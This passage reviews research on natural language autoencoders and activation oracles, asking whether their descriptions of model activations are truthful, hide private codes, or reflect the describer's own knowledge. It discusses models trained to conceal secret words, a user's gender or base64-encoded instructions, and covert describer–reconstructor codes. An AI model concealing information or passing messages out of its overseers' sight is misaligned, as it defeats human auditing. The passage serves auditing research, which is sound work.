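Repetition is more informative when an auditor compares it with how often the same claim appears for other inputs. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, using models that had each learned to conceal one word, either "moon", "ship" or "snow". They gave every model the same prompts, which contained none of these words. The descriptions named a model's own secret word at 12% to 25% of positions, and another model's word at no more than 2.8%. Even a single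 mention was therefore useful evidence, because it was at least four times as likely if the model was concealing that word, although most descriptions didn't contain it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made a similar comparison when early versions of Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in other languages. In five transcripts, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model would switch to, well before it wrote a word in it. Mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, so a general tendency to bring up foreign languages couldn't explain these mentions. The team later found a likely cause of the switching in the training data, where some prompts had been translated into English but their responses had not.

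Agreement between different describers needs the same caution. In Zhao and colleagues' study, one clinical summary described a 17-year-old with chest pain and mentioned no drugs. All three question-answering describers named the blood thinner warfarin, and each gave a different reason: an artificial heart valve, a recent fall and a blood clot. The LatentQA describer also named warfarin for a 67-year-old woman who had trouble sleeping after her son's death. All three describers had learned from the same corpus and target model, so they could easily have picked up the same tendency to name warfarin.

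All three describers also gave the patient, Mrs Wicks, an invented name beginning with G. When Zhao and colleagues used their own method to reconstruct text from the activation, her name came out as "GD". They suggest that these letters can be decoded from the activation even though they don't match the source. If they are right, the describers agreed because they read the same information in the activation, and their agreement is evidence about the activation but not about the patient's real name.

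## False descriptions that still allow the activation to be rebuilt

A false detail can still help the reconstructor. Suppose an NLA mentions the letters in "BANANA" whenever the target model is arranging identical items, whether the problem is about letters or plates. A reconstructor trained alongside it can learn to turn "BANANA" into the vector for that type of problem. When the problem is about plates, the description is false, but it is still rewarded because it narrows down what the activation could be.

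In principle, every claim could be false, as with the imaginary describer that always swaps "Ruby" and "Python". Let σ be any such substitution that never uses the same replacement twice. If the describer outputs σ(d) instead of d, and a new reconstructor R′ undoes the substitution, then

‖v − R′(σ(d))‖² = ‖v − R(d)‖²

The error stays the same for every activation, even if σ turns every true description into a false one.

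Trained NLAs are unlikely to go that far, but a false sentence can also carry information in less extreme ways. It may contain a correct word, such as the last word of the source text. It may get the subject right but the details wrong. Or it may use a private code, in which a phrase has a meaning that only the two models have learned. A reader can learn something from the first two, but a private code would mislead anyone who read it as ordinary English.

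### Adding Carthage to the references

Michael Zhang and Alex Turner (2026) tested how much an NLA depends on the reference descriptions in its warm start. They trained NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's released code, using 20,000 documents instead of 100,000. With normal references, in which Claude picked out two or three features of each text, the NLA reached an FVE of 0.70, compared with Anthropic's 0.75. Zhang and Turner attribute the difference to their smaller dataset. In their other runs, they changed only the references.

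They first added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every reference. The Roman senator Cato is said to have ended his speeches this way, and they chose it because nobody would suspect Qwen of holding this view. After the warm start, the describer reliably added the sentence to its descriptions. Reinforcement learning removed it completely within the first 100 of about 780 iterations.

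The sentence disappeared because it never varied. It carried no information about the activation and used up part of the 150-token limit. A true sentence that appeared in every description, such as "This vector comes from a language model", would presumably have disappeared too.

Zhang and Turner then asked Claude to work a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves, so that it would be harder to remove. One description compared the momentum of an unfinished list to "Carthage's legendary merchant networks". This praise varied from text to text, so it could have carried some information. But only 9% of descriptions mentioned Carthage after 100 iterations, and 0.6% after 200. At the end, 2 of 1,000 did, and neither praised it; one was about a graduate of Carthage College. Zhang and Turner suspect that the metaphors disappeared because plainer wording conveys the same information in fewer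 tokens.

Both results are mildly reassuring because they show that reinforcement learning can remove an opinion that came from the references. But the text it removed was useless or wasteful, and a false claim may not be either of those things.

### Starting from deliberately false descriptions

In the third experiment, Claude had to identify the features of each text and then write something related to them but entirely false. One text advertised a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, and broke off at the word "wheat". Claude wrote that arpilleras came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. It also correctly quoted "wheat" as the final word, but placed it in a digression about Japanese pottery. Claude didn't manage to make every statement false, and it almost always quoted the ending correctly.

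Zhang and Turner then compared this NLA with the normal one on 1,000 new texts. Claude Opus 4.8 split each description into claims and scored each one from 0 (false) to 1 (true), with generous partial credit. It gave nonsense a 0 and skipped claims it couldn't check. Zhang and Turner call this score plausibility rather than truth, because a claim that is wrong about the text might conceivably be right about the model's computation.

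| | Normal references | False references |
|---|---|---|
| Describer's loss after the warm start | 1.39 | 1.43 |
| Reconstructor's FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The reconstructor did much worse with the false references at first, but reinforcement learning closed almost all of the gap. Afterward, 99.3% of this NLA's claims were implausible, yet it rebuilt activations about as well as the normal one. The remaining FVE gap of 0.02 may not be meaningful, since each figure comes from a single run. The two scores alone therefore don't show which NLA learned from false references.

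Even with normal training, the plausibility of the NLA's descriptions fell by almost two thirds as it got better at rebuilding activations. Worse writing may explain some of that fall, because the judge gave nonsensical claims no credit.

Zhang and Turner could not explain why the describer's loss was nearly the same on both sets of references. One reason may be that most of the loss comes from the wording, as in the earlier worked example. Another may be that a true detail missing from the activation is as hard to predict as an invented one.

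The gap is also larger than it looks. If the loss is the usual per-token average in natural logarithms, a difference of 0.04 over 120 tokens comes to 4.8 nats, or about 7 bits, per description. Some of the gap may only reflect a difference in how varied the two sets of texts are.

### What the false descriptions may carry

Zhang and Turner offer two explanations for the high FVE. The first is that a few correct elements are enough to produce it, above all the words at the end of the source text. One test input, a guide to a strength-training technique, broke off at "exer", in the middle of "exercise". The normal NLA described marketing for rehabilitation equipment for elderly people, and the other NLA described a book about exercise programmes. Both were wrong about the source, but both quoted "exer".

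This also shows how an NLA can convey correct information even when almost none of its claims are plausible. A judge would mark as false the claim that "wheat" ends a digression about Japanese pottery, but the reconstructor can still use the word "wheat".

*some observations about nla explanations*, which studied Gemma-3-12B, found that the last paragraph of a description mattered most for reconstruction. It also found that activations at whole words were easy to rebuild, while those at spaces and punctuation were hard. This would be expected if reconstruction relies heavily on the description's quotation of the current token, because a word like "rhythmic" reveals far more about its context than a space does.

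Zhang and Turner also trained an NLA on references that contained only the paragraph about the last token. It reached an FVE of 0.67 after 540 iterations. This supports their first explanation, but not conclusively. The paragraph covers the last token's role and what should follow it, so it often reveals the subject too. Reinforcement learning could also have added other information to the descriptions, because it optimises the whole text, not just the part that resembles the references.

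In a quick follow-up run, the references were the last 64 tokens of the source text. The reconstructor achieved a high FVE of 0.81 when given those exact tokens, but the describer could not reproduce them, and the two models together reached only 0.19. Reinforcement learning raised their score to 0.67. For a text about paleo recipes, the describer wrote a passage on low-carb cooking that had the wrong details but the correct last token. Quite different kinds of text can evidently reach the same score.

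The last words are probably only part of the explanation. In another experiment, with Qwen3-8B, a length penalty shortened descriptions by 28% without lowering the FVE, which means much of the usual text was unnecessary. Under the heaviest penalty, the describer wrote little more than the last few words of the source, and the FVE fell below the level it had reached after the warm start. The reconstructor had not been trained on such short descriptions, which made the drop larger than it had to be, but the result still suggests that the rest of a description contributes something.

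Zhang and Turner's second explanation is that the false details carry information about the activation. Claude probably makes up different things about a textile workshop than about a cookery book, and a reconstructor can learn the pattern. If a made-up origin in Portugal tends to go with Latin American crafts, for example, it helps the reconstructor rebuild the activation. Zhang and Turner compare this to subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's favourite animal by training on numbers that model generated.

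Both explanations may be partly right. The low plausibility is some evidence for the second, since the claims were mostly false but still vaguely on the right theme, which narrowed down the subject. A simple test would be to delete every correct quotation from the false descriptions and measure how much of the 0.68 remains.

### Does ordinary training make descriptions less accurate?

Lek and colleagues followed the standard recipe on three models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B, with references that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had written. They tested the describers every 100 updates. A judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, split each description into separate assertions and compared them with the source text. An assertion was supported if the text stated or reasonably implied it. Assertion risk is the share that failed this test:

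R = (contradicted + unsupported assertions) / all assessed assertions

The judge left out predictions about later text and claims about hidden computation, because the source can't settle them.

Assertion risk rose during training, and so did the number of writing defects per description, such as unfinished sentences, repetition and claims that contradict each other. Lek and colleagues combine the two in a confabulation index:

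I(t) = ½ [ R(t)/R(0) + D(t)/D(0) ]

R(t) is the assertion risk after t updates, and D(t) is the average number of writing defects. The index starts at 1, and its correlation with FVE was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.90 for Apertus and 0.96 for Gemma.

These correlations are weaker evidence about false claims than they seem, because most of the rise in the index comes from bad writing. Defects per description rose by 0.71 to 1.00, to about 1.4 to 1.6, so they roughly doubled or more. Assertion risk rose by at most 11 percentage points, to around 80%, a relative increase of at most about a sixth. FVE also rises throughout a run, and any two quantities that rise over the same period will be correlated, whatever the cause.

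The final level of assertion risk is high in every case:

| NLA | Assertion risk | Tokens in such assertions | Judge picks the true continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% | 98.0% |
| Released, Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 67.5% | 96.6% |
| Released, Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 55.4% | 98.2% |
| Released, Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 56.9% | 99.0% |
| Rerun, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 68.3% | 97.6% |
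| Rerun, Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 44.2% | 96.2% |
| Rerun, Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 41.5% | 96.0% |

For the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA, 7.4% of the assertions were supported. Zhang and Turner found 7.6% for their own NLA on the same target model, using a different judge and scoring method. The rerun on Qwen had a clearly lower risk, so the references or other training details must matter too.

The descriptions became more informative even as they became less accurate. Lek and colleagues paired similar sources and wrote a question with a different answer for each source, such as who lent a book to whom, so knowing the topic alone would not have helped. The judge saw only a description and two possible answers, and it performed at chance without the description. Their figures imply that a matching description raised the probability of the correct answer from 50% to about 60–67% after the warm start,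 and to about 68–82% late in training. (These are geometric means, calculated from the average change in log probability.)

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the describers in their NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 also made many false claims, but the rate stayed roughly flat during training. The target models may account for the difference, since a describer built from a much more capable model may extract more from each activation. The Claude NLAs can also write up to 500 tokens instead of 150, and *some observations about nla explanations* adds that Anthropic trained them with a different reinforcement learning algorithm from the one it used for the open models.

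The studies also used different measures. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted verifiably false claims and graded writing quality separately, and found that the writing did get steadily worse. In Zhang and Turner's test, worse writing could lower the plausibility score even if the describer made no additional false claims. Lek and colleagues measured writing separately too, but their judge also counted assertions that the text neither supported nor contradicted. Nobody appears to have applied one judge to the training runs of both the Claude and the open models, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the models rather than the measures. In all of these studies, though, better reconstruction did not make normally trained describers more truthful.

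### Removing one claim at a time

This is surprising given another Anthropic result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from descriptions by the Opus 4.6 NLA and measured how much the reconstruction error rose. Removing true claims raised it more than removing false ones. Among false claims, removing those related to the text raised it more than removing unrelated ones. Both trends were noisy, so the reconstructor is only a weak check on any single claim. But if true claims help reconstruction more, training should gradually favour them.

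One reason it may not is that a near miss can still be better than leaving the claim out. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that naming the right king lowers the error by 0.010 and naming another king of the same dynasty lowers it by 0.004. If the describer is right with probability p, naming a king lowers the error on average by

0.010p + 0.004(1 − p) = 0.004 + 0.006p

This is positive even when p is 0. Under the judge in the earlier example, a guess raised the expected reward only above 37.5% confidence. Here a guess always raises it, unless the name takes up room that a more useful claim could fill. The reward therefore favors learning the right name, but it doesn't discourage guessing when the describer can't learn it.

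Claims about the wrong subject do impair reconstruction. When *some observations about nla explanations* replaced paragraphs with ones from a randomly chosen description, reconstruction was consistently worse than when the paragraphs were missing. A reward that penalizes the wrong subject but not near misses would produce the usual pattern of right themes and wrong details.

Šekrst and Geld interpret the claim-removal test similarly. They argue that if the score measured truth, false claims would score equally badly however close they were to the subject. The observed order fits a score that measures proximity, with true claims scoring best because they tend to be closest. Šekrst and Geld also point out that the test covered only claims about the input text. Their example is a description with two claims, that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is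 deciding to soften bad news. The first claim alone may be enough to locate the vector. If so, replacing the second with a false one would change the score only as far as the new wording shifted the vector. Anthropic's test does not rule this out.

Denamganaï measured how little a single false claim costs, using the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Its reconstructed vectors miss the true activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one word of the description moves the reconstruction by about 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. For such small angles, Pythagoras' theorem gives a good approximation of the new error:

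√(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06 degrees

The expected increase is therefore 0.06 degrees, the same as Denamganaï measured for edits that made one claim false, such as changing "trademark" to "copyright". Light paraphrases that preserved every claim added more, 1.78 degrees on average, and a description of another conversation added 23.86. During training, the sampled descriptions of an activation differ in many ways at once, and a difference of 0.06 degrees would hardly affect which of them scores highest. Bazzani and Mossing therefore add separate supervision for factual accuracy, while Lek and colleagues' method, Flow-NLA, changes the reconstruction reward itself.

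### Looking for a hidden code

If the describer and the reconstructor had developed a private code, rewording a description should break it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow over training. A code that depended on particular English words would probably not have survived translation.

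Two other changes did lower the FVE substantially. One condensed the description to two or three sentences, and the other removed contradictory claims to make it coherent. Their effect may have grown late in training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that both changes remove information, so the drop is not clear evidence of a code. This is reasonable, but it implies the contradictory claims were helping the reconstructor. Perhaps a describer that is uncertain between two names gives both, and the reconstructor produces a vector somewhere in between, while a person reading the description would see only a contradiction.

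Denamganaï got similar results on 60 conversations with the released Qwen NLA. When a model from outside the pair rewrote a description without changing its meaning, the median damage to the reconstruction was 2.1% of the damage from substituting a different activation's description. For 5% of the rewrites the damage was above 25%, and a reader could not have told which. The outside model was a version of Qwen2.5-7B, so it may share some tendencies with the pair.

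Shuffling all the words of a description did more damage, 15.2%. This isn't necessarily evidence of a code, since ordinary meaning also depends on word order. The small size of the loss is more striking. The reconstructor apparently relies heavily on which words appear and much less on how they are arranged, which would help explain why a false sentence made of the right words can score so well.

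Edits to descriptions are further evidence that the words keep their usual meaning. In the description for the couplet about the carrot, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and "carrots" with "cheese", along with related words. They rebuilt a vector from each version and added the difference between the two vectors to the target model's activation. Opus 4.6 then stopped ending its line with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house", although the change succeeded only about half the time. If the descriptions were a private code, there would be no reason for a plain English edit to change the model's output in the matching way.

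These tests make it unlikely that a code in the wording explains much of the Claude NLAs' performance. They are weaker evidence against a code made of claims. If "Portuguese fishing villages" stands for Latin American crafts, a paraphrase or a French translation preserves the claim, so the reconstructor can still use it. The NLA whose training Zhang and Turner started with false descriptions might therefore pass all the rewording tests.

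Private codes can also arise under other conditions. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that models pass the reconstruction test both by conveying the gist and by using private codes. Private codes probably also arose in Anthropic's early runs without a warm start, in which the text became garbled while the FVE rose.

An outside reader would test the NLA trained on false descriptions better than rewording would. A model that has never trained with the NLA's two models could read the descriptions and try to pick the true continuation of each source text, as the judge did for the normal NLAs. If it did nearly as well as the judge did, the information would have to be in correct words and near misses. If it did badly while the reconstructor still reached 0.68, the NLA's two models would be using conventions that no ordinary reader knows.

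## Answers from the describer's own knowledge or from recovered text

A describer can recover the input text from the activation, as in the Python example, and then answer from knowledge in its own weights. Its answers can be true, specific and dependent on the activation, but they reveal nothing about the target model except what text it was processing. This is harder to notice than an invented name or a false quotation, which anyone with the transcript can spot.

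### Recovery and reasoning

Suppose the target model processes a sentence about paella, and a researcher asks the describer for the dish's country of origin. The describer recovers the word "paella" from the activations, then answers "Spain" because it learned where paella comes from during its own pretraining. It would have given the same answer whether or not the target model had linked paella to Spain.

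If x stands for a possible input text, the probability that such a describer gives answer a is

P(a | v, q) = Σₓ P(x | v) · P_D(a | x, q)

P(x | v) is the probability the describer assigns to text x after receiving activation v, and P_D(a | x, q) is the probability that it would answer question q with a if x were in its prompt. The target model's own answer doesn't appear in the formula. But most describers start as copies of the target, so the two models agree on almost every question of fact, and the describer's own answer will usually match the target's.

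A correct answer is evidence that the describer read the target's conclusion only if the answer would have been less likely without such reading. If the describer would have answered "Spain" either way, the answer is no evidence at all, and a thousand answers of this kind are no better than one. The two explanations make different predictions only where the two models' knowledge differs:

| Who has the fact | If the describer reads the target's knowledge | If it recovers the text and answers for itself |
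|---|---|---|
| Both models | Correct | Correct |
| Only the target | Correct | Wrong |
| Only the describer | No answer | Correct |

Karvonen and colleagues gave the oracle only a single activation in two thirds of their yes-or-no training examples, because it could solve many of these tasks by text inversion if it received activations for the whole text.

### A model that sees only the text

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li and colleagues, a different group from the one that did the 2025 work on self-explanation, tested cases from all three rows. They began with a benchmark from earlier evaluations of describers. Each text mentions something like a country or an athlete, and the describer has to give a related fact, such as the country's currency. An answer counts as correct if the right word appears in its first 20 tokens.

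The target was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the describer was a copy of it trained on LatentQA. For comparison, the researchers gave an ordinary copy the text and the question, but not the activations. They also trained an inversion model to reconstruct the input from the target's activations, and had the ordinary copy answer from the reconstruction.

| Fact to name | Describer | Original text only | Reconstructed text only |
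|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Country of a food | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Position of an athlete | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Sport of an athlete | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Maker of a product | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On average, the activations gave the describer no advantage over a model that had only the text. With Ministral-8B in both roles, the text-only model scored 0.68 and the describer scored 0.61.

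The describer's lead on the two athlete questions is statistically significant. The scoring may explain part of it. A chat model often writes a long preamble and can run out of its 20 tokens before it names the sport, while LatentQA training teaches short answers. But that wouldn't explain why the describer did significantly worse on food, so the athlete questions could be a real exception.

The benchmark would give about the same score whether or not the describer recovers the text, so the tie on the average does not prove that it does. The inversion experiment shows that recovery is feasible. Li and colleagues trained the inversion model on 8.8 million web passages, using activations from layer 15 of the target's 32. When it received the activations of every token, it reconstructed the benchmark texts almost verbatim, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping phrases. The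 last two columns of the table never differ by more than 0.01, so the activations retained almost all the information that mattered for these questions.

Inversion recovers much less text from a single activation. The best inversion model for that case scored 13 on BLEU and got details wrong. It turned "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" into a move to the Emirates Stadium in the same year, and it changed the date of an American release from May to September 2003. Answers based on these reconstructions were right 31% of the time on average. Patchscopes, the untrained method, scored 38% from a single activation, but it had 32 attempts at each question, one for each layer the researchers patched the vector into. Text inversion is therefore a more complete explanation for describers that receive a whole prompt's activations than for natural language autoencoders, which receive one.

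### People who do not exist

Li and colleagues needed facts that only the target model had been trained on, so they invented 72 people. Their dataset, PersonaQA, gives each person a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. A language model wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews about each person, and the researchers fine-tuned the target model on these texts.

The dataset has three versions. In the original, the attributes fit the person's name, so a model could guess many of them. PersonaQA-Shuffled keeps the names but redistributes the attributes, which makes guesses based on the name misleading. In PersonaQA-Fantasy, the names and the attributes are both made up. These are parts of one row from each:

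| Version | Name | Country | Drink | Music | Sport |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaQA | Mohammad Aziz | Pakistan | Kashmiri chai | Classical | Cricket |
| Shuffled | Mohammad Aziz | France | Pisco sour | Alternative rock | Skiing |
| Fantasy | Gravos Brixuna | Veloria | High Mountain Martini | Melodic Fusion | Zephyrball |

The researchers then gave the target a sentence such as "My name is Mohammad Aziz" and passed its activations to a describer that had never trained on the biographies. On the original version, the describer named the right country 72% of the time. On the shuffled version, it named 3% of the countries correctly and scored no more than 8% on any attribute. On the fantasy version, it scored zero on all six attributes, although the target could supply 50% to 92% of each kind of fact when prompted directly.

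In the clearest result, only 3% of the countries the describer named matched the shuffled facts that the target model had learned, while 94% of the same answers matched the original, unshuffled list. When the target had learned that Mohammad Aziz was French, for example, the describer would typically still answer "Pakistan". Li and colleagues did not tell the describer the name, so it must have recovered the name from the activations. It then guessed the country that people with such names usually come from.

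The score of zero on the fantasy version is weaker evidence than it looks, because a correct answer required the describer to write "Veloria", a word it had never seen. Even if the target's activation contained a component that the target would turn into "Veloria", the describer would have had no chance to learn to connect that component with the word. The shuffled version is a fairer test because its answers are ordinary words.

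The describer may also have failed because the activations didn't contain the facts. A model that has just processed "My name is Mohammad Aziz" doesn't necessarily need to retrieve his favourite drink yet. Li and colleagues examined this with a larger fantasy dataset of 200 people and at most ten possible answers per attribute. They trained probes on the activations for 160 people and tested them on the other 40. The probes were right 25% of the time on average, compared with 10% for random guesses among ten options. Either the activations encode the facts only weakly at that point in the text, or 160 examples are too few to train a good probe. This makes the describer's failure less surprising, but it doesn't justify answering "Pakistan" with confidence.

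### When the describer has facts that the target lacks

In a reversed version of the experiment, the same researchers taught fantasy facts to the describer and had it read an ordinary Llama model that had never encountered them. A describer that reported only the target's knowledge would have scored zero, but this one scored 27% on average and 45% on favourite foods. In a separate test, it averaged 24% on people whom the target had studied and the describer had not. An auditor who saw only these scores could not have told which target had learned the facts.

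It is less clear that the describer was recalling what it had learned about each person. Before its LatentQA training, the same model could state most of the facts it had learned, except the countries, so recall alone should have produced higher scores. It could also have guessed a likely food, since there were only about ten possibilities. Either way, every correct answer came from the describer's own weights, and a reader would have wrongly concluded that the target had learned those facts.

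Real audits rarely involve invented people, but the same confusion arises with real facts. Jakkli and colleagues encountered it when they tried to use oracles to expose censorship in Qwen3-32B. They had found earlier that the model has learned facts about politically sensitive events in China but gives false answers or refuses when asked about them. An oracle might reveal these facts, but it was itself a fine-tuned copy of Qwen3, so it had also learned them in pretraining.

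The experiment used three prompts, about the persecution of Falun Gong practitioners, the events at Tiananmen Square in 1989 and the detention of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The oracle always distinguished the sensitive subjects from banal ones. But an ordinary copy of Qwen that saw only the transcript did about as well on most prompts, and on two of the three subjects it gave more detail about what the target was censoring.

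The researchers then removed the activations and asked the oracle the same questions. It disclosed censored information more readily than before, and its answers about Falun Gong and Tiananmen were sometimes better than those it gave with the real activations. They attribute this to oracle training, which they say had partly undone the model's censorship. This training teaches the model to answer many kinds of questions about instructions and hidden information, which may weaken its tendency to refuse. Three prompts are too few to measure how often this happens, but one clear case is enough to show that an oracle can reveal information that the target model is supposed to withhold, even with no access to that model.

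A describer can also add its own calculations to a description. In *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, Chalnev considers a researcher who uses an activation from partway through a math problem to find out which intermediate results the target has computed. If the describer recovers the preceding text from the activation, it may solve the problem itself while writing the description, and the researcher would mistake its result for the target's.

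His own experiments don't show this happening, since his describer mostly gave stock numbers for arithmetic. The risk probably grows with the describer's ability, since a describer that is better at math can solve the problem after recovering less of it. Sums that the target gets wrong would be more informative than sums it gets right, because a describer that read the target's result would repeat the mistake, while one that solved the problem independently would tend to give the correct result. But a describer copied from the target might make the same mistake without reading the result.

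### Secrets that are not in the text

Karvonen and colleagues answer the text-inversion objection with targets that have learned something in fine-tuning that their prompts don't contain. They trained each oracle on the original model and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned copies. (Training an oracle on the secret-keeping model itself can create blind spots, the subject of *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026).)

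In their Taboo test, 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B had each learned to give hints about a different secret word without ever writing it. The target received a prompt such as "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?" and gave a harmless reply. When asked for the secret word, the oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. Always guessing the same word from the 20 would be right 5% of the time, so 21% is a modest but real success. Reconstructing the prompt could not have helped the oracle, because the secret word wasn't in it.

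In another test, the target had been fine-tuned to treat its user as either male or female and to deny knowing which. The oracle identified the gender in about 97% of cases. The prompt only asked what gender the model had on file, so the text again did not reveal the answer.

The result for hidden instructions answers the objection less convincingly. A copy of Llama-3.3-70B had learned to follow an instruction written in base64, a simple encoding of text as letters and digits, without disclosing it. The oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, against 52% for the best earlier method based on internals. But the encoded instruction is in the prompt, so an oracle that received the activations of every token might recover the encoded string and decode it without reading the target's translation. Recovering such a string exactly is surely harder than recovering ordinary prose, but the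 test doesn't rule out this possibility.

Karvonen and colleagues also gave oracles the difference between the activations of a fine-tuned model and those of the original model on the same prompt. Subtraction removes much of what the two sets of activations share, including traces of the text. The fine-tuned models had learned to give bad advice on finance, medicine or extreme sports, and the prompt asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. An auditing agent that read the oracle's descriptions typically identified the subject of the bad advice, which earned 2 points out of 5. An agent using a more elaborate method scored about the same. Higher scores required noticing that the advice was unsafe or the model misaligned, and most of these models behaved normally outside their narrow subject.

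The test by Torrielli and colleagues with the words "moon", "ship" and "snow" provides similar evidence about natural language autoencoders. A describer that only recovered the text would have produced the same descriptions for all three models. The describer was trained only on the original model, so it could not have learned which copy had which word.

### The second attempt at PersonaQA

Karvonen and colleagues also built their own version of PersonaQA-Shuffled, because the original wasn't public. It has 100 people and 500 texts about each. In one example, the name Ahmed Hassan is paired with Italy, jollof rice, sangria and cricket. Again the target saw only "My name is" and a name, and the oracle had to answer questions such as "What is this person's favorite food?"

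On the open models, an untrained describer was about 5% accurate and the fully trained oracle 14%. On Claude Haiku 3.5, the trained oracle was 35% accurate. Li and colleagues' describer averaged under 4% on their own shuffled dataset, so the trained oracles seem to have obtained information that it did not.

How much they obtained is uncertain, because an oracle that always named the most common favourite sport would get some answers right without reading the activations. The proper baseline is the score from always giving the most common answer to each question, which may be higher than the untrained describer's 5%.

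The targets may also have been poor sources. They answered more than 80% of open-ended questions about the people correctly, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, where guessing gives 50%. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned facts are not robustly present in the activations. However, the oracles did better on the yes-or-no questions than the Llama and Qwen targets themselves. An oracle without access to the fine-tuned facts would have no obvious way to do that, so this is some evidence that the oracles were reading the activations to some degree, though the result also depends on how evenly the correct answers were split between yes and no.

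Differences in training explain part of the disagreement with Li and colleagues. On Qwen3-8B, an oracle trained only on LatentQA did poorly on both PersonaQA and Taboo. Adding classification and the prediction of neighbouring tokens to the training produced large gains. It is surprising that practice at recovering text helps an oracle find facts that are not in the text. Perhaps predicting neighbouring tokens teaches it to distinguish activations more finely, which also helps it find those facts.

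### Whether fine-tuning makes the secrets too easy to read

The usual objection to these results is that fine-tuning a model on one narrow subject leaves an unusually strong trace. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence. It studied 33 models narrowly fine-tuned to hold false beliefs, give dangerous advice, hide a word or express a love of cats.

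Their method compares each fine-tuned model with the original on 10,000 random texts unrelated to its fine-tuning. At each of the first five token positions, they averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations. When they decoded these averages into words with Patchscopes, 20% to 80% of the top words were related to the fine-tuning subject, depending on the type of model. For the cat-loving model, which was fine-tuned only on sequences of numbers, the top words included "cat" and "kitty". This suggests that fine-tuning changed the models' activations even on unrelated text.

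An auditing agent that used these differences identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models after at most five exchanges with each. Without the differences, the best agent identified it for 39%, even with 50 exchanges. So an oracle that names a fine-tuned secret may be picking up a signal present in almost everything the model processes.

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every fine-tuning text is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing "cake" all the time. In three models, they replaced the part of the activation along the trace's direction with the original model's value. Predictions on the fine-tuning texts got worse in all three, and predictions on ordinary text improved in two. Chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no detectable trace.

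Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data weakened the trace considerably, even at one unrelated text for every ten relevant ones. Karvonen and colleagues had mixed in unrelated text for their secret-word and gender models, and for the models that gave bad advice, where ordinary chat made up half of the data. Minder's 91% is therefore not enough on its own to dismiss their results.

But mixing in unrelated data is not a reliable remedy. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) taught small models one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often. An activation oracle then described how each model's activations differed from the original's on unrelated prompts, and a language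 model that hadn't been told the quirk tried to identify it from the descriptions. Mixing clearly lowered the success rate in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

The way a model had acquired its quirk mattered much more:

| How the model acquired the quirk | Quirk identified from the oracle's descriptions |
|---|---|
| All directly trained models, on average | 41.1% |
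| Changes to a small part of the original preference training | 10.8% |
| Imitation of another model that had the quirk | 16.3% |

The 10.8% is especially relevant to auditors because that training method comes closest to how a model might pick up an unwanted habit in ordinary development. The researchers altered or added less than 2.5% of the examples in a normal stage of training, instead of fine-tuning a finished model. The models had only about a billion parameters and the quirks were trivial, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger systems. But the oracle's success varied several-fold even though the models being compared behaved roughly alike.

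### How the results fit together

In the secret-word results, the trace is in the activation and not in the prompt, so an oracle that reports it is reading the activation rather than inverting text. The objection about traces does weaken the inference from fine-tuned secrets to knowledge that a model acquired in the ordinary way, because that knowledge may leave no such constant signal.

The tests also require different kinds of information. A model that hides one word can represent that word at every position, and a model that assumes its user is female needs only a single constant component, so the oracle can succeed in both cases by finding whatever is always present. On PersonaQA-Shuffled, a constant trace might show that the model has learned about people's favourite foods, but not that Ahmed Hassan's is jollof rice. The target has to retrieve the fact for this person, and the describer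 has to read it instead of answering from its own associations with the name. The open-model oracles reached only 14% on that test, and LatentQA describers scored close to zero.

The two sets of findings are therefore compatible. Li and colleagues show that describers can answer from recovered text and from their own knowledge, and that at least some do so when the target has learned something different. Karvonen and colleagues show that oracles can do more than this, since recovered text can't account for the secret words or the gender results. An auditor can't tell from either result which process produced a particular answer.

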